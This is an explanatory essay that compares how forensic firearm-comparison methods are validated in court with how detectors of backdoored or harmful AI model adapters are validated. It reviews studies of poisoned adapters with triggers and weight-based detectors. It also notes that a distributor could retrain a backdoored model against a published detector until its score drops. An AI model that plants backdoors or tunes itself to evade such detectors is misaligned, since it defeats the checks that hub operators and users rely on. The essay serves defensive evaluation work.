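Faigman, Scurich and Albright (2023), in *Scientific Guidelines for Evaluating the Validity of Forensic Feature-Comparison Methods*, offered something looser than PCAST's conditions. They took as their model the guidelines that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed for deciding whether an association, such as that between smoking and cancer, is causal. Their own four are:

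- plausibility: there is a sound reason to expect the method to work
- sound research design and methods
- intersubjective testability: other researchers can repeat the work and get the same result
- a valid way to reason from group data to a statement about an individual case.

Faigman and colleagues point out that an applied science usually starts with a basic discovery, followed by a theory of how some process works and what makes it fail. Researchers then base an invention on the theory and test it. Forensic comparison mostly skipped the early steps. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) recounts that forensic methods began as aids to law enforcement, and that people accepted them because it seemed obvious that anyone can judge whether two things look alike. An auditing classifier that researchers have simply trained on labelled models has a similar history. It may work, but there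 is no theory to predict when it will stop working.

The fourth guideline is the most demanding, because studies produce facts about groups, such as the share of comparisons that examiners get wrong, while a court wants to know about one bullet. Suppose that examiners correctly identify 90% of true matches and wrongly identify 1% of non-matches. Police submit 1,000 guns, and half of them fired the bullets in question. The examiners make 450 correct identifications and 5 false ones, so about 1% of their identifications are wrong. Now suppose that the police collect every gun in a neighbourhood, and only 10 of the 1,000 fired the bullets. The examiners make 9 correct identifications and about 10 false ones, so an identification is now slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though the examiners' skill hasn't changed.

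Even with the right starting odds, the error rate may come from the wrong group of cases. An average rate covers strong and weak examiners, clean and damaged bullets, and guns from factories with different processes. If the gun in the case comes from a production line that leaves heavy subclass marks, the relevant rate is the one for that line, and quite possibly nobody has measured it. An unqualified statement that this gun fired this bullet does not account for the starting odds or the choice of group. A statement that an uploaded model has a backdoor would have the same problems if its only support were a detector's average performance on a laboratory's collection of models.

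An official assessment of all this research is overdue. In fiscal year 2018, Congress began funding reviews of forensic methods by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, and NIST had started one on firearms by 2020. In late November 2026, the web page for NIST's *Firearm Examination* still had no draft, though NIST promised to release one for 60 days of public comment. NIST (2025) published a working group's report, but it covers only a single study of bullet comparisons.

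### How the courts responded

Judges have had to rule without that proof. In *Abruquah v. State*, decided in June 2023, the Supreme Court of Maryland reviewed a murder trial in which a firearms examiner testified that bullets from the scene came from the defendant's revolver. The court held, by four votes to three, that the trial judge should not have allowed that testimony. The examiner could have said that the marks were consistent with the revolver, but the studies didn't support an unqualified statement that it had fired the bullets. The majority objected to how the studies handled inconclusive answers, and noted how often examiners disagreed with one another or with their own earlier answers. The dissenters thought that the trial judge had acted within his discretion and that a jury could weigh the weaknesses.

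The ruling closely follows the fourth guideline, although the court decided the case before the guidelines were published. The court's remedy is less satisfactory, because "consistent with" could describe one gun in ten or one in a million, and a juror can't tell which.

An amendment to Rule 702 took effect that December. The side that calls an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, and the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of the methods to the facts. The first change mostly clarified existing law. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had left the requirements for juries to weigh, when judges were supposed to enforce them. In a note to the amendment, the rule-makers advised forensic experts who use subjective methods not to claim absolute certainty,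 and said that judges should receive an estimate of the error rate where possible. PCAST had asked for much the same. But the rule has no list of conditions like PCAST's, so each judge still decides which studies are good enough.

### Evidence from machines

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for judges, says that software now does some of the comparing and that this raises its own issues. Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI system, but it doesn't clearly cover the system's output when no expert presents it. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin: no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

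Federal rule-makers published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025, but it isn't law and may never be. It would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, a term most commentators found too broad. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules declined to move the proposal forward and rewrote it to cover only artificial intelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* records that the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed at all. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

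The May draft still shows what experienced judges and lawyers would ask of a detector. It defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which would probably include a logistic regression that scores adapters. According to Furman, a judge should consider whether the training data are representative enough for the case, whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it.

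The committee also thought a judge should usually exclude the output of systems that nobody can explain, unless the side offering it has an expert describe how the system was trained and produces evidence such as validation studies with a low error rate. That exception would be risky for auditing classifiers, because the rule that detected learning rates had an error rate of zero on held-back adapters from the same experiment. A judge could catch the mistake only by asking the question about similar circumstances, and would need to know which circumstances matter.

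## What do black-box studies of examiners measure, and what do they miss?

*A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) measured how often examiners match a cartridge case to a gun that didn't fire it, and how often they rule out the gun that did. It came from the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory in Iowa and was the only firearms study whose design satisfied PCAST in 2016.

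### A test with known answers

In casework, the correct answer isn't known, so the researchers made their own evidence. Partners at West Virginia University fired 800 cartridges through each of 25 new Ruger SR9 pistols and recorded which pistol had fired each one. This record is the study's *ground truth*.

Each examiner received 15 sets of four cartridge cases. Three cases in each set came from one pistol. The fourth, the questioned case, came either from the same pistol (a same-source set) or from another SR9 (a different-source set). Every examiner got five same-source and ten different-source sets in random order, without being told how many there were of each.

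No pistol appeared in more than one of an examiner's sets, so the comparisons were independent and a decision about one set did not help with the next. In the ten-barrel test, by contrast, every barrel had fired at least one of the unlabelled bullets, so an examiner who had matched most of those bullets to barrels had a hint about the rest.

The design was also open, meaning the questioned case might have no match. PCAST's tally of earlier studies, which Cuellar reproduces, suggests how much this matters. In four closed-set studies, examiners made 2 false identifications in about 10,200 conclusive answers. In a partly open study by the Miami-Dade police laboratory, they made 4 in 192, a rate about a hundred times higher.

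Finally, the researchers blinded the study. The staff who dealt with examiners didn't know what was in the packets, so they couldn't give hints, even by accident. The staff who scored the answers didn't know whose they were. The examiners knew they were being tested, though they didn't know the right answers.

Of the 284 examiners who enrolled, 218 sent back results. They compared 1,090 same-source sets and wrongly eliminated the pistol in 4, a false negative rate of 0.37%. In 2,178 different-source comparisons, they made 22 false identifications, a false positive rate of 1.0%. Five examiners made 20 of those 22 errors, so the average rate doesn't describe most examiners. Baldwin and colleagues therefore also fitted a model in which each examiner has their own error rate. With this model, they estimated an average false positive rate of 0.94%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36% to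 2.26%.

These rates are for individual examiners. The researchers asked them not to use their laboratories' usual peer review, which might have caught some of the errors.

### Three false positive rates from the same answers

The 1.0% depends on what one does with the verdict "inconclusive". The 2,178 different-source answers consisted of 22 identifications, 735 inconclusives and 1,421 eliminations, and they give three quite different rates:

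| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Baldwin and colleagues counted inconclusive answers as correct, because examiners using the AFTE scale are supposed to give that answer when the marks don't show enough detail. Researchers at the FBI later made the fullest case for this choice in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022). They point out that dirt, corrosion or a hard impact can wipe out the marks on a bullet. An examiner who then declines to answer hasn't said anything false about the gun, and would do more harm by guessing.

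That is a good reason to let examiners answer "inconclusive", but a weaker reason to score the answer as correct, since an examiner who gave it every time would have a perfect record. In the Ames study, 45 examiners gave that answer for all ten of their different-source sets, so they added 450 correct answers to the calculation without ruling out a single pistol. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) reports that a commercial provider of proficiency tests treated inconclusives as errors until about 1998, and that it seems to have stopped partly because of high error rates in firearms examination.

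PCAST got its false positive rate of 1 in 66 by leaving out the inconclusives. This makes sense as a measure of how often examiners' conclusions are wrong, since a jury is most likely to be misled by an examiner who reached one. But the rate then depends on how freely examiners eliminate guns, and some laboratories forbid eliminations when the class characteristics agree. If every laboratory had that rule, the 1,421 eliminations would have been inconclusives, and the same 22 mistakes would have given a false positive rate of 100%. The rate would have been 1.0% if examiners had instead called all 735 inconclusives eliminations.

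The argument for counting inconclusives as errors is that every set had a right answer and the examiner didn't give it. In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), Cuellar compares examiners to students who write "inconclusive" on an exam and expect full marks. Baldwin's data partly support this argument. Examiners gave inconclusive verdicts on 34% of different-source sets but only 1% of same-source sets, whereas poor marks should have made them about equally unsure of both. They also judged only 2.3% of the known cartridge cases to be badly marked. Baldwin and colleagues concluded that most of the inconclusive verdicts came from training or agency policy. On different-source sets, 45 examiners always answered "inconclusive" and 96 never did.

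So 35% is a fair measure of how often the examination failed to clear an innocent person's gun, but a poor estimate of the risk that an examiner will match one. Someone whose pistol hadn't fired the cartridge case had about a 1% chance of a false match, a 34% chance of no answer and a 65% chance of an elimination. A court learns more from those three numbers than from any single rate, and they can be reported without settling the argument about scoring. NIST similarly recommends giving courts fuller summaries of the validation data. Its researcher Steve Lund says that error rates suit only situations where all cases seem equally hard and experts must answer yes or no.

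An inconclusive verdict can be evidence for the defence. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), a study of 228 examiners, also found that inconclusives were more common when the cartridge cases came from different guns. Examiners' conclusive answers were right more than 99% of the time for both same-source and different-source pairs. With inconclusives included, the share of correct answers fell to 93.4% for same-source pairs and 63.5% for different-source pairs. A juror who treats "inconclusive" as neutral may therefore underestimate how much it supports the defence, by an amount that depends on the laboratory's policy.

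### The Ames-FBI study

The FBI and the Ames Laboratory then ran a larger and harder test. Monson and colleagues report its accuracy results for 173 examiners and 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. The researchers chose ammunition with steel parts, which take marks less readily than brass, and mostly used guns with consecutively or sequentially made barrels and slides. One of the three gun models, the Jimenez JA-Nine, has a reputation for strong subclass marks. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) explain in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* that a broach (the tool that cut the grooves in these barrels) may last a hundred barrels or more, so they collected barrels made at different points in the broach's life.

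This study is closer than the ten-barrel study to the test needed for subclass marks, because it used both related barrels and an open design. About two thirds of the sets had no match.

Monson and colleagues used the same kind of model as Baldwin and estimated false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets (95% interval 0.31% to 1.42%) and 0.93% for cartridge cases (0.55% to 1.57%). The false negative rates were 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases. About 80% of examiners made no errors on bullets, and a similar share made none on cartridge cases. Thirteen examiners made nearly half of the errors.

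The different-source answers show what the headline figures leave out:

| | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Different-source comparisons | 2,842 | 2,835 |
| False identifications | 20 | 26 |
| Inconclusives | 1,861 | 1,434 |
| Eliminations | 961 | 1,375 |
| False positive rate, inconclusives correct | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| False positive rate, inconclusives left out | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| False positive rate, inconclusives as errors | 66.2% | 51.5% |

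The usual false positive rate was no higher in the second study than in the first, but the share of inconclusives among different-source comparisons rose from 34% to 51% for cartridge cases, and it was 65% for bullets. Examiners seem to have mostly responded to difficult evidence by declining to answer, which is what one would want them to do. So a low false positive rate is weak evidence that they can tell such guns apart, because they reached no conclusion on most of the different-source bullets.

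The overall rates also average over easy and hard pairs. Monson and colleagues left the effects of manufacturing order to another paper, so their 0.66% figure isn't an error rate for consecutively made barrels.

### Volunteers and missing answers

Critics object to much more than the inconclusives. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), which Cuellar co-wrote, concluded that every study it reviewed had flaws serious enough to invalidate it, and that examiners' error rates remain unknown.

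One of these problems is who takes part. The statisticians Khan and Carriquiry found that every black-box study to date had relied on volunteers, who may be better or more careful than their colleagues. They also argue that the Ames-FBI study's entry conditions shut out many people who testify. Of 60 firearms experts whose CVs they found in a legal database, only 38% were both AFTE members and publicly employed. Their comparison probably overstates the exclusion, because Monson and colleagues say that the study didn't require AFTE membership, and 18 of the 157 participants who answered a question about accreditation worked in unaccredited laboratories.

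Monson and colleagues reply that nobody has shown volunteers to be better than other examiners. That is true, but volunteers could still be better. The FBI has nonetheless used the study in court to describe qualified examiners in general.

The other problem is missing responses. In the first Ames study, nearly a quarter of enrolled examiners sent nothing back, though those who responded left only two different-source sets blank. In the Ames-FBI study, about a third of those who expressed interest never took part. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that participants left about 35% of their assigned comparisons undone over the study's three rounds. If examiners skip the comparisons they would have got wrong, the published error rate will be too low.

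Khan and Carriquiry ran a simulation to show how far off a measured false positive rate could be. They gave 173 simulated examiners 20 comparisons each and made ten of them very error-prone. About 18% of all answers went missing, but an answer that would have been a false positive had an 87% chance of going missing. Among the remaining answers, the false positive rate was 0.7%, the same as the real study's figure for bullets, while the true rate was 3.6%.

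The simulation shows only that the true rate could be much higher than the published 0.7%. After the FBI released part of the data, Khan and Carriquiry acknowledged that the real pattern differed from the simulated one, since all the false positives came from examiners who had no missing answers. Monson and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between examiners who completed fewer bullet comparisons and those who completed more. But with so few errors, that analysis could easily have missed a real difference, and it couldn't include people who never returned a packet. A list of which comparisons each examiner received and left blank would help to settle whether the true rate was higher, but the FBI hadn't released one when Khan and Carriquiry wrote.

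### Asking the same examiner twice

In later rounds of the Ames-FBI study, some examiners unknowingly received the same sets again. Dorfman and Valliant analyzed the bullet results and found that examiners disagreed with their own earlier verdict on 21% of same-source sets and 35% of different-source sets. When a different examiner did the second comparison, the disagreement rose to 32% and 69%. Some of these verdicts differed only in which of the three grades of inconclusive they gave, but even with the grades merged, two examiners disagreed on 45% of different-source sets.

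The study called repeatability satisfactory because most examiners agreed with themselves more often than their *expected agreement*, the rate that would occur if the second verdict were unrelated to the first. Suppose an examiner ignores the bullets and randomly picks "inconclusive" 60% of the time and "elimination" 40% of the time. The two verdicts will still agree in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. Dorfman and Valliant are right to reject this standard, because beating it shows only that an examiner isn't choosing at random, which is a very low bar for evidence in a murder trial.

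A more informative measure is the share of the gap between chance and perfect agreement that examiners close. For different-source bullets, the pooled counts give an agreement of about 28% expected by chance and 65% observed, so examiners closed about half the gap.

In 2,815 repeated comparisons, examiners switched between identification and elimination only 23 times. Most changes were between a definite answer and an inconclusive one, as happens when people have no fixed threshold. Examiners falsely declared an identification on at least one of two looks at 26 different-source sets, but did so both times for only 2 of them. This gives some support to both research teams' point that a second check could catch many false positives. The check would probably have to be blind, since a reviewer who knows the first verdict may go along with it.

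### Eliminations

Most of the debate concerns false identifications, which can help convict an innocent person. Cuellar argues that false eliminations get too little attention. Of the 28 studies she reviewed, only 45% reported both error rates. An examiner who eliminated every gun would never make a false identification, so a false positive rate means little without the false negative rate.

A wrong elimination can also incriminate someone. Suppose police are sure that one of three guns fired a bullet, and the examiner eliminates two of them. The jury will conclude that the third gun fired it, even though nobody has matched its marks to the bullet. If either elimination was wrong, the jury will blame the wrong gun, so a higher false negative rate means more false accusations in such cases.

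The Ames studies don't test how well examiners eliminate guns with different class characteristics, because every set in both studies came from guns of a single make and model. Yet Cuellar quotes AFTE as saying that examiners most often eliminate a gun because of such a difference. Examiners can make mistakes about class differences. In one study she cites, 29 of 67 participants failed to eliminate a gun on an item that the designers had intended as a plain class difference. In another, examiners attributed a third of their eliminations to class differences when the test contained none.

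Neither Ames study used damaged bullets. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024) later gave 49 examiners 3,156 comparisons that included damaged bullets. They noted that no previous study had measured accuracy on such bullets.

### Behaviour under test

Chumbley and colleagues called the Ames-FBI study "true double-blind". The FBI researchers called it "declared double-blind" when they published the accuracy results in a journal, which is more accurate because the examiners knew they were in a study. Monson and colleagues say hiding this would have been nearly impossible to organise and would have broken the rules on informed consent.

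Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped mock cases into examiners' ordinary work without telling them which cases are tests. Undark reports that an examiner who correctly spots a mock case gets a gift card, while one who mistakes a real case for a mock one owes the laboratory's director a dollar. One examiner noticed that a gun smelled too old for its supposed history.

Because of these lapses, *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025) could use the Houston data to compare examiners who realised that they had a test case with those who did not. The Hawthorne effect is the tendency of people to act differently when someone is watching. According to Undark, examiners who realised that they had a test case were 43.5% more likely to call it inconclusive. This fits an older discrepancy. Examiners in a 2022 survey said that about 20% of their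 casework was inconclusive, while some studies have had rates above 50%.

If examiners are more cautious when they know they are being tested, and researchers count cautious answers as correct, the published false positive rates are too low for casework. But the Houston evidence is limited, because only three of eleven examiners spotted any mock cases for each type of evidence. The mock cases they spotted may also have been unusual in other ways, such as how hard they were to compare. Two researchers in the field objected to the paper, and one said that comparing a single laboratory with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". The journal opened an investigation.

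Monson and colleagues had argued in advance that any such effect should cancel out, because examiners in a study may try harder but also lack a second reviewer and know that nobody's liberty is at stake. Those influences do work in opposite directions, but nobody has measured them, so there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

### When the test population shares a confound

Better recruitment, complete answers and real blinding would make the error rate more trustworthy, but only for the kind of evidence the researchers used. Baldwin and colleagues chose the Ruger SR9 partly because it cost as much as 25 to 30% less than a comparable Glock. That was a sensible saving, but the 1.0% error rate was measured only on new pistols of one model, firing one brand of ammunition.

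Baldwin's study may also contain a confound, which is harder for readers to spot than a narrow population. The ammunition came from two manufacturing lots, and each pistol but one fired cartridges from only one lot. Going by the study's list of pistols and lots, the cases in a same-source set almost always shared a lot, while in about two thirds of different-source sets the questioned case came from a different lot than the cases it was compared with.

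Nothing suggests that examiners noticed a difference between the ammunition lots, which may have looked identical. If the lots did look different, an examiner could have correctly eliminated about two thirds of the different-source sets without looking at a toolmark, and would hardly ever have eliminated the right pistol. The study would still have had known ground truth, independent comparisons, open sets and blinding, but its error rate would have partly measured how well examiners recognise ammunition.

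Firearms studies have some natural protection against this. Examiners judge pairs, and in Baldwin's design every pistol contributed to both same-source and different-source pairs, so an oddity of one pistol couldn't reveal the answer. An auditing classifier usually judges one model at a time. A model either has the backdoor or doesn't, so all of its peculiarities fall in one class. If every backdoored model went through the same training process, the peculiarities of that process fall in one class too.

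A detector might recognise one training recipe and ignore behaviour, flagging 99% of the models made by that recipe and 1% of all others. In a black-box study where every backdoored model comes from the recipe and no clean model does, its true positive rate is 99% and its false positive rate is 1%. If the recipe accounts for one in ten backdoored models and one in ten clean models on a public hub, the detector flags 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.8% of each group, so its results there give no information about which models are backdoored. Testing a hundred times as many models from the study's two sources would make the 99% estimate more precise but would not reveal this problem.

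AI auditors have an advantage over firearms examiners because they can produce as much ground truth as their computing budget allows. The Ames-FBI researchers had to fire 28,250 rounds and post packets of bullets to examiners for two years. An AI laboratory can train hundreds of adapters and choose the recipe for each, though it still has to check that each one learned the intended behaviour, as Bulut's failed models showed. The laboratory wastes this advantage if it runs one script hundreds of times, which is the easiest way to produce that many adapters.

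Auditing classifiers have the disadvantage that the makers of models can adapt to the test. Gun manufacturers have no reason to design breech faces that fool examiners, though people do sometimes sand or grind the marks off a gun. But someone who wants to distribute a backdoored model can run a published detector on each version and keep adjusting the training until the score drops. An error rate measured on models made before the detector's release doesn't show how often the detector will be wrong once model makers can do this.

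## Do detectors that read weights respond to the behaviour or to the training run?

Training changes a model's behaviour only by changing its weights, so detectors that read weights are the most likely to pick up traces of how the model was made.

### From a weight change to a verdict

Most weight-based detectors work the same way. The auditor first computes the weight change ΔW, which for an adapter means multiplying its two thin matrices together in every layer. A study may have a few hundred labelled adapters with millions of numbers each, and a classifier trained directly on that many numbers could fit any set of labels. So the auditor reduces each adapter to a short summary and fits a simple classifier to the labelled summaries.

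The crudest summary is the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which measures the size of the change. Other summaries come from a *singular value decomposition*, which splits the matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input (v) and adds one direction to its output (u). The singular value σ is the strength of the piece, and the strongest piece comes first. An auditor can also use a *random projection*, which reduces the entries to a few hundred randomly weighted sums.

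How a detector summarises the weights partly determines which training artefacts can affect its verdict. Suppose a weight change has two pieces, with strengths 4 and 3. Its norm is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the stronger piece has 4/7, or 57%, of the total strength. If every entry doubles, the norm becomes 10, but the 57% share and the directions stay the same. A detector that uses norms can therefore misclassify a high learning rate as a backdoor, while one that uses only directions avoids that particular error. Random projections carry information about both size and direction.

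### Two thousand adapters with random settings

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether their detectors were using content, dataset identity or training artefacts. They used legal adult content as a stand-in for abuse material, and trained 1,000 image-generator adapters on adult images and 1,000 on ordinary images. They chose each adapter's settings at random so that, for example, a high learning rate would be no more common in one class than in the other. Ranks ranged from 4 to 256, learning rates varied by a factor of 100, and the numbers of training steps and images each ranged from 1 to 1,000. The adapters' norms were also similar across the two classes.

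The paper compares two detectors. One uses random projections of the raw weights, with 256 numbers per layer. The other, *Gaussian probing*, feeds the adapted model 1,024 samples of random noise and averages its internal activations, stopping before the model produces an image. Gaussian probing reads activations rather than weights, but it is a useful comparison because it measures how a weight change affects the model's computation.

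Both detectors separated the classes almost perfectly on held-back adapters. Because the settings were random, learning rate and rank probably don't explain this. But the result doesn't show that the detectors respond to what an adapter can do. Adapters were trained for 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, so if each was equally likely, about a quarter had a single step, which teaches a model almost nothing. The near-perfect score therefore suggests that the detectors detect what kind of data an adapter was trained on, whether or not it learned to reproduce that data. This is consistent with the study's labels, which describe training data, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know what an adapter can do.

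### Pairs of datasets

Suriyakumar and colleagues also held out one ordinary dataset and one adult dataset from training and tested on those two. Raw weights did better than probing on two of the three image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, but worse on the third, SDXL.

To find out why, they paired the datasets and trained classifiers to tell which of the two an adapter had learned from. A summary that contains only content should succeed when one dataset is adult and the other ordinary, and should do no better than chance when both are the same class. Probing came close to this pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, while raw weights could distinguish datasets whether or not they were the same class. On SDXL, probing seemed to pick up both content and dataset identity.

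Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that raw weights did better on unseen datasets because they reveal dataset identity, and that probing is more trustworthy even where it is less accurate. This doesn't quite follow. A classifier can't recognise a dataset it has never encountered, so relying on dataset identity should have made raw weights less accurate in that test. The pairs test shows that a classifier can pick up dataset identity when trained to, but one trained to separate adult from ordinary content may make little use of it. On all three generators, the method that generalised better could also tell datasets apart, perhaps because it kept more information of every kind, including content.

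The result for raw weights has a less favourable explanation. The adult datasets may share something besides their content, such as image quality or how people collected them, and a classifier could use that on an unseen adult dataset too. With only three adult datasets, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Public adapters and the size of the change

The adapters that people upload do not have randomised settings. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected just over 1,000 SDXL adapters from the public site CivitAI and labelled them using their metadata, sample pictures and user reports. The adult adapters had higher learning rates, as already described, and a median rank of 64, against 32 for the others. Detectors that used raw weights and detectors that used probing did about equally well, but so did a classifier given only the norm of each layer. A detector could therefore get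 a good score on this collection from the size of the weight changes alone.

They then trained both detectors on the original adapters and tested them on adapters in which they had rescaled every layer's change to a norm of 1:

| Detector | AUROC on original adapters | AUROC after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Responses to random inputs | 0.924 | 0.943 |

This supports the suspicion that the raw-weight classifier was using size as a shortcut. It must also have been using something else, because 0.832 is still far above chance. The drop is less certain than it looks, because the margin of error widened from ±0.012 to ±0.095, which puts the upper end of the second estimate at 0.927, above the original score.

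Rescaling may also change what the adapter does, because a layer that training barely changed now counts as much as one it changed heavily. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat the rescaled adapters as functionally unchanged. The steady score for probing makes that plausible, but comparing outputs before and after rescaling would test it directly, and this can be done when the content is legal.

They also argue against using every available signal, even if training habits reliably distinguish harmful adapters and missing one would have serious consequences. People can change their training habits without changing what the adapter does, so a detector that relies on those habits will soon stop working. It would also burden people who train harmless adapters at high ranks.

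Finally, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the detectors on small collections of adapters specialised in abuse material, held by authorised organisations, with 18, 34 and 74 adapters for the three generators. Probing identified all of them, and on the worst of the three generators it wrongly flagged about 4% of ordinary adapters. Detectors using raw weights did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87, probably because there were so few examples relative to the number of weights. The harmful adapters reached the researchers by a different route than the ordinary ones, and the paper omits the details for good reasons, so outsiders can't rule out that provenance helped the detectors. The researchers present the result as evidence that the groups are separable in these data, and don't claim near-perfect detection in deployment.

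### Using a direction instead of a size

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute took a different approach to the same screening problem in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) They summarise an adapter by u₁, the direction it adds most strongly to each layer's output. They trained no harmful adapters, and their main benchmark has 957 harmless ones in seven categories, including birds, scenes, textures and synthetic faces of different apparent ages.

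They also randomised the settings, and the classifier still identified the category with an average AUROC of 0.976. They then tried to predict the settings from the same u₁, and the scores were all close to chance: 0.51 for rank, 0.55 for learning rate and 0.43 for the optimiser. This tests the question more directly than most studies do, and u₁ does well on it. Rescaling the adapters did not affect the detection of age, as expected, because u₁ is a direction and rescaling does not change it.

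But the settings didn't vary much. The ranks were 8, 16 and 32, the learning rates differed by at most a factor of four, and the two optimisers, Adam and AdamW, are similar enough that they might leave indistinguishable traces under any method. The same researchers surveyed 63,288 public adapters and found ranks ranging from 2 or below to 128.

Ruling out the settings doesn't rule out dataset identity, since each category mostly came from its own dataset. Birds were an exception, with pictures from two collections. Africa and colleagues trained a bird detector on one collection and tested it on the other, and got AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.85 in the two directions, compared with 0.957 when they pooled the collections. They conclude that u₁ reflects the subject and not merely the source. That seems right, but the lower scores suggest that the source contributes as well. (Part of the drop may have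 another cause, because the birds in one collection were all woodpeckers of a single genus.)

The results for age avoid this problem, because all the faces came from one dataset. The classifier distinguished three age groups with an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers also trained 270 adapters on mixtures of two age groups, in proportions from 10% to 90%, and the detector's estimate rose with the actual proportion (rank correlation 0.94). A stray training artefact seems unlikely to explain that correlation.

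Norms carry information about the subject even when the settings are random. A classifier using only the norm of each layer identified the seven categories with an AUROC of 0.850. The number of pictures may partly explain this, since Salama and colleagues found that it affects the size of the change.

One experiment comes closer to testing for backdoors. It used 60 adapters in which the age of the people depicted depended on a trigger, and 60 that had learned the age without a trigger. The detector recovered age with an AUROC of 0.83 in the first group and 1.00 in the second. It also told the two groups apart perfectly, but they had gone through different training procedures, so it could have been detecting only that difference rather than the backdoor.

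### A perfect score on 34 adapters

In the image studies, most or all of an adapter's training data usually belongs to the category the detector is meant to identify. A backdoor can come from a few examples among hundreds, which leaves less to detect.

Lelle nevertheless reports an AUROC of 1.000 from a single number per adapter. The detector computes the norm of the change in each of the 196 matrices that an adapter modifies, adjusts it for the size of the matrix and takes the standard deviation of the results. This standard deviation is high when the change is spread unevenly over the network. All 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones.

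As in Bulut's matched pairs, both groups had the same task, rank, learning rate and number of training steps, so these settings can't explain the result. But the gap between the groups was narrow. In units of 10⁻⁴, clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 and poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119. The gap of 0.010 is only about a third of the clean adapters' range, although Lelle describes it as much larger. One more clean adapter could easily have closed it, and four clean adapters are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Lelle also picked this statistic as the best of 19 on the same 34 adapters, without a separate set to test it on.

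### Backdoors that didn't work

Some of the 30 poisoned adapters had unreliable backdoors. In the adapters trained on the least poisoned data, the trigger worked only 31% of the time on average, but the detector still flagged them.

Three more adapters, which weren't among the 34, are even more informative. They were trained on so few poisoned examples that the trigger had essentially no effect, working 0%, 0% and 1.7% of the time. Although they behaved like clean adapters, they scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the highest clean score. The last score is also higher than the average for adapters whose trigger worked 31% of the time (1.079) or 73% of the time (1.085).

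These failures come close to the second hypothetical change in the first section, where the model is made the same way but the behaviour disappears. A detector of behaviour should have given a different result, and this one didn't. It seems to respond to poisoned examples in the training data. The evidence is thin, since there are only three such adapters. They also came from a separate series of training runs, which may explain part of the difference.

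Whether this is a defect depends on what the auditor wants. A hub might want to know about a failed attack, because somebody attempted it, and Lelle treats the early warning as an advantage. But a positive verdict then shows only that the training data contained something odd, and harmless oddities might also produce one. Poisoned examples and ordinary labelling mistakes both contradict the rest of the data, and fitting contradictory examples probably takes a larger weight change. All four clean adapters were trained on the unaltered dataset, so the study doesn't show whether the detector can tell deliberate poisoning from accidental mislabelling.

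Lelle's other detector runs the model on a list of possible triggers and counts how often each one changes the answer. Lelle reports trying it on one failed adapter, which it did not flag.

In another experiment, Lelle ran a backdoored model but replaced some of its activations with those of a clean model, a few layers at a time, to see which parts the backdoor needed. The backdoor relied less on the matrices that had grown most under poisoning, by 2.9%, than on another set that had grown by only 1.9%. Replacing the outputs of the first set cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 10% at best, while replacing those of the second cut it to 3%. Lelle tested only a single pair of adapters, but the result is a reason not to assume that the behaviour depends most on the weights that changed most.

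### A larger model and a different rank

Lelle repeated the study on a model from the same family with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. The backdoor was easier to implant in the larger model, but the detector's AUROC fell to about 0.65, measured on four clean and 19 poisoned adapters. None of the 19 statistics had an AUROC above 0.70. The *random seed*, an arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples, affected the score more than poisoning did. Poisoning raised the average score by about a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation, compared with about four standard deviations in the smaller model.

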